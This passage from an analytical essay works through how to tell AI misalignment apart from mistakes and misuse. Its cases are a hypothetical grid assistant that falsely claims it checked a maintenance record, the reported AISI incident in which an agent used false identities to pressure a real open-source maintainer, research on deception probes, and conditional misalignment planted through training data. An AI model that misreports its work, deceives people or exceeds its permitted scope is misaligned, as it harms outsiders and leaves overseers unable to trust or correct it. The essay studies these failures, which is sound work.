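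For the grid assistant, an equivalent question is whether it opened the maintenance record in that session. The investigators have already asked this, and it sometimes answered correctly. But guessing would also give the right answer to a yes-or-no question some of the time. The investigators would need to ask in many sessions where the assistant had opened the record and many where it had not. If it answered "yes" equally often in both, its correct answers would be luck.

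Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the related gap between a model's beliefs and its statements. The test first elicits a belief from the model, then pressures it to state the opposite. If the model sincerely reports a false belief, that counts against its accuracy but not its honesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the test as having more than 1,500 examples in six categories, which include inventing statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods and doubling down on an earlier false statement.

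Shah and colleagues expect more capable systems to make fewer mistakes. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that frontier models of the time had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure, even though most scored well on tests of truthfulness. This supports treating misalignment and accident as separate problems.

MASK would be only partly useful in the grid investigation. In one of its categories, the relevant facts are in the system prompt (the developer's or deployer's standing instructions to the model), so testers don't need to elicit a belief. The grid case is similar because the session shows whether the assistant opened the record. But MASK tests models under pressure to lie, and nobody pressured the grid assistant. The benchmark would also miss a habit of sincere error. If training had produced an assistant that "believes" it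 has checked whenever it answers a question about a record, its statements would match its beliefs. It would be classed as honest but inaccurate on MASK, even though it would still be misaligned under the intrinsic-reason test.

### Reading the answer from the activations

Probes could avoid this difficulty because they don't rely on a model's statements about itself. But a probe trained on one kind of falsehood may not detect another. The usual score for a probe, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest statement, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

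*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests how well probes transfer between types of truth and lying in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of material they were trained on. Those trained on any one of five types of truth also worked well on the other four and on some earlier honesty benchmarks, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying. A probe trained on a further type, which the paper calls expectation-inverted lying, scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it mostly ranked truths and lies the wrong way round. Probes trained on all the types together scored high on every type.

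The failure on sycophancy matters for the grid case because a false claim to have checked may also stem from what raters approve of. In the same paper, probes transferred much better between sycophancy and other types in base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. This later training appears to make a model represent sycophancy differently from other falsehoods. A general lie detector might therefore miss the grid assistant's claim even if the activations contained the relevant information.

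Other work from 2026 also found that probes are sensitive to their training material. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports near-perfect scores of at least 0.998 that collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles restored them to about 0.98, even on styles the probe had never seen, but failures across domains remained. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single universal probe improved on their baseline by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they picked the best probe for each type of deception after the fact. They also note that earlier probes raised false alarms on answers that were not deceptive. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to improve transfer to new material by restricting a probe to the more abstract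 patterns in the activations. This closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained directly on the target material in an insider-trading test, but only 25% in a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

A probe that transfers perfectly between topics may still not be detecting lies. A probe in *Rift* (2026) scored 1.000 when transferred between geography, science and history, but every lie in the experiment came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer from a short, direct question. As the paper acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt rather than the lie.

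The grid investigators could avoid some of these problems by training a probe on the assistant's own sessions. Labelling the examples would be easy, since the software logs whether the assistant opened a record before claiming that it had. They would have to vary the wording and keep some sessions aside for testing. If the probe worked on those, and altering what it detected also changed the assistant's answers, they would have good evidence of an intrinsic reason, and therefore of misalignment. If the probe found nothing, that would be much weaker evidence against misalignment, because the definition refers to what someone could predict in principle and a better probe might succeed.

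### An agent that pressed a software maintainer

Investigators had far more evidence than a single transcript in a case that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made public in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had asked AI agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

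In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. It used false identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

If the maintainer had given in, any harm would have been human-mediated, because a person would have approved the code relying on false assurances. Unlike the grid operator, the maintainer could inspect the code before approving it. A member of the public also grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. Even so, AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

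The agent seems to have been trying to finish the task. AISI writes that it took these actions to solve the challenge, that nobody had instructed it to deceive, and that the deception emerged as a by-product. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic similarly said that the model was not pursuing goals of its own and stayed focused on its assignment throughout. An agent's designers want it to finish its tasks, so they would endorse this aim, but they would not endorse giving it priority over a stranger's interests. That priority is the candidate for an intrinsic reason.

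The behaviour also had possible extrinsic causes. In a number of runs, AISI's instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agent to avoid social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security. AISI accepts that its own choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, but says the faulty instructions don't fully explain it, because in some runs the agent acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

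The most important possible extrinsic cause was missing information. Mythos 5 may have thought the maintainer was a character in the simulation, in which case its conduct might resemble the joke at the funeral. In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real. The Obsolete newsletter article *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes contradictory passages from the agent's reasoning. Early on, the agent ruled out one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later it concluded that "the consequences are genuine" and continued anyway.

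In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by giving the agent the missing fact. They took the agent's summary of its own work from just before it submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the agent continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

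After about four additions, Mythos 5 would say more often than not that going ahead was harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16 additions, it went ahead in every observed run. With a further section telling it outright not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If it had attacked because it didn't know the maintainer existed, telling it about the maintainer should have stopped it.

The agent's errors about the maintainer were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human developers who use such assistants also keep these files. It made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability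 is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at completing the task. It resembles the reasoning of the trading system that comes to believe whatever lets it continue, and it means that even if the agent sincerely believed the maintainer was simulated, the case would not be a mistake.

Anthropic's own replays complicate this account. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs. Infobae reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% after researchers edited its notes to warn that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. The warning therefore made a large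 difference before the attack began. But the model could have considered the possibility of harm without being warned, and a failure to consider it is still a fact about the model.

Comparisons between models also suggest that the surroundings were not the only cause. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while no other model exceeded 8%. However, the newer Anthropic models often suspected they were in an alignment test, so their lower rates may not mean they behave better outside such tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated,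 which makes its figure hard to interpret.

Under the intrinsic-reason test, the maintainer case is misalignment, though a badly configured evaluation contributed. This verdict is much firmer than any that could be reached about the grid from one transcript, but Järviniemi and colleagues point out that they had little information about training and relied heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers. A model may also be able to answer a question correctly without having the answer in mind while acting. Across the models they tested, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model that would recognise the harm if asked, but never raises the subject, "knows" only in Shah and colleagues' broad sense.

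### Does every error become misalignment?

One objection to that broad sense is that it makes nearly every error misalignment. Every false answer has some cause in a model's weights or training, and designers don't endorse false answers. If any such cause counts as an intrinsic reason, the category of mistakes is almost empty.

Shah and colleagues' own examples partly support the objection. They classify the advice to put glue on pizza as a mistake, but the system had access to the sarcastic text behind it, and poor recognition of sarcasm is a property of the model, not its environment. They also attribute mistakes to "a lack of capabilities or information". Although missing information is extrinsic, a missing capability seems intrinsic.

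The same problem arises in classifying hallucinations. *HalluClear* (2026), a scheme for diagnosing errors in AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, has a category for errors caused by missing factual knowledge. The paper notes that any error could be described as ignorance of some fact about the interface, so it limits the category to knowledge about the wider world, such as what a mandala looks like.

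A similar restriction could fix the intrinsic-reason test. It could count only factors that push the system towards the harmful output, and not the absence of something that would have prevented it. A reward for confident reports counts, and so does a part of the model that tracks what the user wants to hear. Failing to recognise a joke is only an absence, so the pizza advice would remain a mistake unless a probe showed that the model had detected the sarcasm and ignored it. Shah and colleagues don't state this rule, but it fits most of their examples, including a newly designed compound with destructive properties nobody could have predicted, which they say would generally be a mistake.

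The restriction doesn't remove the difficulty, because gaps and pushes often occur together. A model may not know the answer to a question but give one anyway because training rewarded guessing over admitting ignorance. The ignorance is a gap and the confident guess results from a push, so many ordinary hallucinations would still count as misalignment. A stricter test could require that the system internally represented the truth when it gave the false answer, but this would exclude sycophancy and the trading system, where the fault lies in what training encouraged the system to say or believe.

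Another option is to drop the question of what the system knew. AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects its limits. The grid assistant fails that standard whenever it reports a check it didn't make, and nobody needs a probe to establish this. But this standard is even broader, since a model that is merely bad at arithmetic also fails it.

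The objection is therefore stronger against the label than against the test. Asking where the reason lay still separates an outdated record from a trained habit of false assurance, and those need different repairs. In the grid case, the assistant's ignorance about the crew would have done little damage if it had said that it had not checked. Its claim to have checked was the dangerous part, and it is reasonable to attribute that claim to the system if training encouraged it. But Shah and colleagues call misalignment a broad category whose risks vary significantly in likelihood and severity. An incident report that gave only the label would put an assistant with a habit of false assurance in the same class as a planning system that fabricates polls to get its way.

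## Does inconsistency make it an accident?

"Misalignment" sounds like the wrong word for the grid assistant's inconsistent answers, because people expect a misaligned system to do the wrong thing reliably and associate erratic behaviour with faulty equipment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure this distinction in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They argue that failures look like misalignment when a system keeps making the same error, and like industrial accidents when its errors vary from one attempt to the next. Their example of an accident is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

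### Bias and variance

The measurement uses a standard result in statistics. Suppose a system answers the same question many times. Let *y* be the right answer and *f* the system's answer on a given attempt, both written as numbers. If 𝔼 stands for the average over attempts, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big]}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[f]-y\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

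Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers spread around their own average. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high has only bias, while one that reads 20 grams too high half the time and 20 grams too low the other half has only variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} \;=\; \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

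The measure is 0 when every attempt goes wrong in the same way and 1 when the errors cancel out on average. Hägele and colleagues chose a ratio to study what a model's errors look like separately from how often they occur.

### What the study found

The models, which were at or near the frontier in summer 2025, included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks (GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and the broader MMLU), repairs to real software from SWE-Bench, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten different sets and collecting three samples with each.

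Their firmest finding is that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or acted, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. Longer reasoning might just reflect a harder question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were about as accurate as the rest, but their errors were much more incoherent. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

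On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they were more incoherent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that they learned where the target was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

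Hägele and colleagues also tested ensembling, or combining several attempts into one answer. They took 320 samples from o4-mini for every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. They consider the method impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt before making another. An assistant that only answers questions doesn't have that problem, so an operator could ask it five times before touching a switch.

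### A hundred questions to the grid assistant

Suppose investigators ask the grid assistant 100 times whether the line is clear, in sessions where it has not opened the record, and in 10 of them it falsely claims to have checked. If a false assurance scores 1 and an honest reply scores 0, the right answer is always 0. The average score is 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the total error is 0.10 and error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.10 = 90%. By the standard of *The Hot Mess of AI*, this looks like an industrial accident.

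Now suppose the investigators reread the transcripts and notice that all ten false assurances came in sessions where the operator had mentioned that the shift was running late. She had not mentioned it in any of the other 90. Nothing about the assistant has changed, but the figures have:

| Sessions | False assurances | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
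| The 10 with a late shift | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| The other 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined, as there is no error |

The assistant responded consistently to time pressure, although its behavior looked random. An analyst who pools all the sessions would call it erratic, while one who looks only at the late shifts would say that it always tells hurried operators what they want to hear. Both calculations are correct, but only the second holds time pressure fixed.

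Ensembling by taking the majority of five replies would cut the rate of false assurances from 10% to just under 1% if they were independent and random, but it wouldn't help if the late shift caused them, because all five replies would then be false.

The published method also pools results across contexts. The 30 samples for a GPQA question come from ten prompts with different worked examples, so they mix randomness in the model's choice of words with differences between the prompts. If one set of examples reliably led a model to answer wrongly and the other nine did not, the effect would count as variance.

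The example also shows a problem with separating the kind of error from its frequency. For a single yes-or-no behaviour that goes wrong with probability *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The total error is *p*, so error-incoherence is 1 − *p*, and the measure adds no information beyond the rate. A false assurance given once in a hundred sessions is 99% incoherent whatever produced it, so any rare failure will look like an accident.

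In Anthropic's replays of the maintainer case, scored the same way, Mythos 5 has an error-incoherence of 17% without the warning in its notes (an attack rate of 83%) and 87% with it (an attack rate of 13%). It would be odd to conclude that a few lines in the notes had turned a misaligned model into an accident-prone one.

Investigators can do better by repeating the question many times within each of several circumstances. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of whether models' probability estimates fit together as the law of total probability requires, uses a similar design. It puts the same item to a model in three wordings and treats each discrepancy as

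$$r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}$$

where μ is the part that persists for item *i* under every wording and *e* is the noise that comes with wording *k*. Confusingly, the paper reserves "incoherence" for the persistent part, so a noisy model can count as coherent there and as highly incoherent under the definition in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

For the grid assistant, the circumstances might include a late shift, a storm or a new operator. Differences in its errors between these circumstances would reveal tendencies, and the variation left within each would be closer to real noise. But there is no natural point at which to stop dividing the circumstances further. If the investigators also fixed the random numbers that the software uses to pick each word, the assistant would in principle give the same reply every time, and every error would be bias. They could also search old transcripts for so many features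 that one matched the false assurances by chance, so a pattern found that way needs to be tested on new sessions.

### What critics and authors disagree about

RobertM objects in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, but he isn't reassured that it won't coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. By the same definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent.

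In a comment on RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors conceded that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The abstract on the conference page for *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", which the authors later changed to "error-incoherence". The same comment listed two other kinds of coherence that the study did not measure: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with each other. The second matters in a control room because an assistant that varies between sessions could still stick to the same false story throughout the one session the operator sees.

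Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the paper, accepted the point about the broken model but defended the main idea. He thinks RobertM's hypothetical model would put people in a much better position. If it pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would vary across copies of the model and over time. He made an exception for a model whose training had directly taught it a goal contrary to people's interests.

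They also disagree about how model size affects coherence. RobertM thinks most of the experiments show that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and points out that error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size in four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that he claims only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. The study's revised blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent. That seems right, and it means the study provides little evidence about whether a more capable grid assistant would fail more erratically.

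RobertM's most useful objection for classifying incidents is that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the optimiser experiment consistently missed the target because they couldn't follow the path to it, and nobody would say they had a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. It can, but investigators still need the distinction. Suppose the grid assistant opened the record every time and always misread the code for "crew on site" as "crew off site". Its error would be pure bias, yet most people would call the resulting death an accident, so consistency doesn't prove misalignment.

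Another critic accepts that models make less consistent errors when they reason for longer, but doubts that this reveals anything about the models. Perhaps a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whoever was reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out, because the effect would come from the question itself. The correlation still holds, so a deployer could expect less consistent errors from long sessions, but the objection makes it weaker evidence of how future systems will fail.

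A further criticism is that the variance term combines at least three failures with different causes:

- The model saw the crucial information early on but lost track of it during a long task.
- The information was one lookup or one question away, and the model never sought it.
- The model took everything into account and did the harmful thing anyway, because its training had left it with the wrong priorities.

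The critic proposes a test for each. If repeating the information just before the decision fixes the behaviour, the model had lost track of it. If an explicit prompt to look for more information fixes it, the model had failed to look. If the behaviour persists after both changes, the problem is the model's priorities. The critic expects lost information to explain most of the variance but reports no experiment.

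Not opening the record looks like a failure to seek information, but falsely claiming to have checked it does not. A prompt that made the assistant open the record would prevent the situation that led to the false claim, but it would not show what caused the claim. Hägele and colleagues list the study of complex incoherent behaviour in natural settings as an open problem.

### A lasting goal and a cause in training

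Inconsistency does count against some explanations. If the grid assistant had a standing aim that a false assurance always served, and was competent enough to pursue it, it would give the assurance nearly every time. A rate of 10% makes that combination unlikely. Sohl-Dickstein applies the same reasoning to a deceptive schemer, which he says would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about a particular outcome people did not want.

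This depends on testing the system in the situations where its aim leads to the bad outcome. A schemer that lied only when it expected nobody to check would be honest in most tests, and its few lies would look like noise. It also depends on scoring the outcome the system is aiming for. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably on purpose, so her individual plays vary a lot even though her winnings don't. Similarly, an assistant that wanted the line energised might claim a check to one operator and cite company policy to another. Investigators who counted only false claims of checking would find it erratic, even if it consistently got lines energised. Mythos 5 also made many kinds of excuses, all of which favoured continuing its attack.

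An inconsistent behaviour can still come from training, because training can make a behaviour more likely without making it certain. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Conditional misalignment*, because they put the cause into the training data themselves. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and answers containing insecure code (code with security holes that the user had not asked for). Earlier research had found that training on insecure code alone can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

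After training on the mixture, GPT-4o looked harmless in standard tests. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. But when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, which resembled the insecure-code examples, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the training data. They also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

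In the grid example with the late shift, fixing the context removed all the variance, but here it does not. Even with the formatting instruction, more than three quarters of the answers were fine, so pooling them and scoring each as misaligned or not gives an error-incoherence of about 78%. Yet the misbehaviour came from the training data, and for GPT-4o its overall rate rose with the share of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, so their percentages don't show how often commercial assistants behave this way. But one clear case is enough to show that inconsistent behaviour doesn't imply a cause outside training.

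Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective and the gap between that objective and what its developers intended. They believe their tasks involved no meaningful gap between objective and intention, but warn that such a gap could dominate the errors of capable models when the objective is poor. They conclude that badly chosen training goals deserve relatively more attention. The explanation that best fits the grid assistant is that raters rewarded confident reports of completed work. That would be a gap between objective and intention, which the study was not set up to detect.

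Such a fault can also appear mainly as variance. Suppose the assistant makes a false claim of checking in 10% of sessions because of those rewards, and would never have made one without them. The fault in training then accounts for the whole error of 0.10, of which 0.09 is variance. An investigator who treated the variance as bad luck would attribute to chance nine tenths of an error that the raters caused.

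To find a cause in training, investigators have to explain why the rate is 10% rather than zero. The developer could compare versions of the assistant from before and after the raters' feedback, or retrain it with rewards only for checks that the software log confirms, and see whether false claims become rarer. A fall in the rate would point to an intrinsic reason, even if the remaining false claims were as unpredictable as before. The grid company can't run either experiment. It's still worth the company asking its assistant the same question a hundred times to learn how often, and in what circumstances, to expect false assurances, but it won't learn what causes them.

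## The person in the chain: misuse, overreliance or neither

Even a full explanation of why the assistant claimed that a check had been done would not tell us how to classify the operator's part in the death. She energised the line, so an investigator might tick "misuse" if the incident form has a box for it. Whether that would be right depends first on which meaning of "misuse" the investigator has learned.

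### Two meanings of "misuse"

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, used "misuse" in their own sense long before the current taxonomies of AI risk. In a 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that could have helped, often because it gives frequent false alarms.

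Misuse in this sense does not require bad intent. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, apply the word to failures that people bring about "inadvertently". One of their examples of a poor partnership between people and automation is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

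Lee and See do not require intent for misuse, but most AI taxonomies, including that of Shah and colleagues, do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, also separates misuse from misalignment and from failures that nobody intended.

The operator's act is therefore misuse in only one of the two senses. She relied on a single answer instead of the maintenance record, which Parasuraman and Riley would probably call misuse. Shah and colleagues would not, because she meant no harm. The reverse case is a fraudster who has a chatbot draft letters to pensioners and corrects every draft before posting it. He doesn't overrely on the chatbot, but he is plainly misusing it in Shah and colleagues' sense.

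Some writers use "misuse" for both deliberate and unwitting acts. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, counts malicious misuse as an intentional harm and, in the next sentence, lists users who "unknowingly misuse the system" among the causes of unintentional harm. A reader who sees only the word "misuse" in an incident report may try to keep malicious people away from the assistant, when the operator needed a screen that showed which files the assistant had opened.

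The term "abuse" causes similar confusion. Parasuraman and Riley use "automation abuse" to mean that designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role then tends to become a by-product of the automation, and she may rely on the machine too much or too little. The grid company's procedure fits this description because it left the operator to ask a question and operate a switch, with no easy way to check the answer. François and colleagues have a comparable category, "inappropriate deployments", which includes harm from misunderstandings about how a model actually behaves. They say such harm often results from a lack of due diligence but involves no specific abuse of the system. The two papers use "abuse" differently, but both focus on the people who introduced the system.

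### Four states of mind

Overreliance describes how much the operator trusted the assistant. It leaves open whether she should have known better, and for that an investigator needs to know her state of mind. There are at least four possibilities:

1. **Misled despite reasonable care.** The company has told her that the assistant reads the record. She asks the question that the procedure prescribes, and nothing on her screen suggests that the assistant skipped the check.
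2. **Careless.** Her screen lists the files that the assistant opened. The list is empty, but she doesn't look at it.
3. **Aware of the risk.** Colleagues have warned her that the assistant sometimes claims checks it hasn't made. The shift is running late, she thinks the line is probably clear, and she goes ahead.
4. **Intending the harm.** She wants a particular worker dead. She asks the assistant when he will be on the line and energises it then.

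| Operator | Did she hold a false belief? | Overreliance? | Misuse, as Shah and colleagues define it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled despite reasonable care | Yes | Yes, through no fault of hers | No |
| Careless | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aware of the risk | She thought the line was probably clear | No | No |
| Intending the harm | No | No | Yes |

Only the murderer misuses the assistant, and her plan works only if its answer is true. If it had wrongly told her the line was clear, the worker might have lived. This holds for any falsehood that hides the victim, because someone who believes nobody is on the line can't energise it in order to kill the person there. So in cases like the grid death, showing that the operator believed the assistant is enough to rule out misuse.

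The operator who knows the risk is hard to classify. She has a fair idea of how often the assistant is wrong, so she doesn't trust it more than its reliability warrants. She knowingly risks another person's life, which is neither overreliance nor misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader wording, which covers unethical uses, might include her. Otherwise she falls into the gap between accident and misuse that Krueger complained about, and a form with only those two labels would class her with the operator who took every reasonable precaution.

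Whether the operator was careless depends partly on her working conditions. Parasuraman and Riley list several factors that affect how well people monitor a machine, including workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and the prominence of its status indicators. The deployer controls her workload and often her display. In the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people were less likely to correct the AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. If opening the maintenance record means logging in to another system, more operators will skip it than if it takes one click. No lives depended on the annotations, so the effect could be smaller in a control room, or larger if the operator is busier. Before calling her careless, an investigator should find out how much time and effort checking would have taken.

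Saeri and colleagues offer a way to separate the operator's contribution from her responsibility. They divide responsibility into the capability to address a risk, the obligation to do so, and causal influence, which belongs to anyone whose failure to act lets the harm happen. The operator has causal influence in all four versions, because the line stays dead until she acts. In the version where she took reasonable care, she had little capability to detect the false claim and no obligation from her employer to look further.

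Their panel judged AI users and affected members of the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors the most responsibility for addressing them. The panel was judging 24 broad kinds of risk over five years, so its findings can't establish who was at fault in one control room. But they are a reason not to treat the person nearest the harm as the obvious place to start when assigning fault.

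### When the system helps to form the intention

Some false statements give a person a reason to harm someone. Suppose the assistant tells the operator that the man on the line is a saboteur about to cut the power to a hospital, and she energises the line to stop him. She has been misled, but she also intends to hurt him. The violent missions that the father alleges in *Gavalas v. Google* would be examples of this.

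Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse requires a user to use the AI system to cause harm. The operator in this example uses a switch to cause harm, for a reason the assistant gave her, so on a literal reading she hasn't misused the assistant. If she then asks it how to bypass the protection on the breaker, she has misused it, and the case becomes a mixture, which Shah and colleagues allow for.

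François and colleagues observe that a user's intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time. They suggest also considering the user's ability, which helps estimate how much damage someone could do but doesn't help when the system caused the shift in intent. An investigator would do better to find where the harmful aim first appears in the transcript and who introduced it. If the user brought the aim to the conversation, the label is misuse. If the system introduced it, the investigator should focus on the output that did so and ask where it came from, as with any other misleading output.

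This works less well for a user who arrives with a grievance that the system then agrees with. Suppose the operator already believes that the worker is sabotaging the line, and the assistant replies that her suspicions sound justified. The assistant has introduced no new aim, and she might have acted without it, but agreement can still affect what people do. Business Standard describes a study of 11 AI models and 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in March 2026, which found that sycophantic answers could make people less likely to take responsibility or try to resolve a disagreement. Those effects fall well short of violence, but they suggest that an investigator should be careful with the user's own account, because someone reassured by a chatbot may sincerely believe that the fault lies elsewhere.

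A person can also form a deliberate plan with a system's help without intending harm. According to Business Standard, the parents of Bowen Wan allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication and hide the plan from her doctors, and that she died as a result. OpenAI said the case involved an older version of ChatGPT. If the allegation is true, she lowered her dose deliberately but did not intend to die, so her decision was not misuse.

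### The football match that never took place

The West Midlands Police case is much better documented than these lawsuits, and it involved several people. On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on safety at events, decided to exclude away supporters from Aston Villa's home match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The match was played without them on 6 November. After the decision, the police gave the group a document stating that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United in November 2023, but no such match took place.

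In a letter to Parliament, Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, traced the error. On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft's Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the result to the "silver" commander, who was responsible for the tactical plan and noted it there. The intelligence manager repeated it at a meeting of the operation's senior command on 17 September, and on 23 October it went into the document for the Safety Advisory Group.

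The false match went uncorrected for seven weeks, although the police force could have checked it against a list of fixtures. A specialist football officer had also run a Google search, but Guildford describes no attempt to compare the two results. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reported to the Home Secretary that some of the document's contents had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had taken no part in preparing it. The Home Affairs Committee, made up of members of Parliament, was harsher in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). It concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence", and that the Safety Advisory Group had not challenged the police evidence enough.

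The invented match had little to do with the original decision. Police commanders already had the claim about it in September, when they were still planning to admit the away supporters. They changed their minds after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October and a review of official Dutch reports, both about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The Home Affairs Committee calls the force's assessment of those events the "tipping point". According to Cooke, the invented match was not in the briefing on 16 October, when the group decided on the ban. It reached the group in the document for a meeting on 24 October.

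It could still have mattered at that later meeting, because the group's chair had promised to consider the issue afresh. But the sentence that Cooke quotes gives only the opponent, the competition and the date, so someone who believed it would have learned nothing about how Maccabi's supporters behave.

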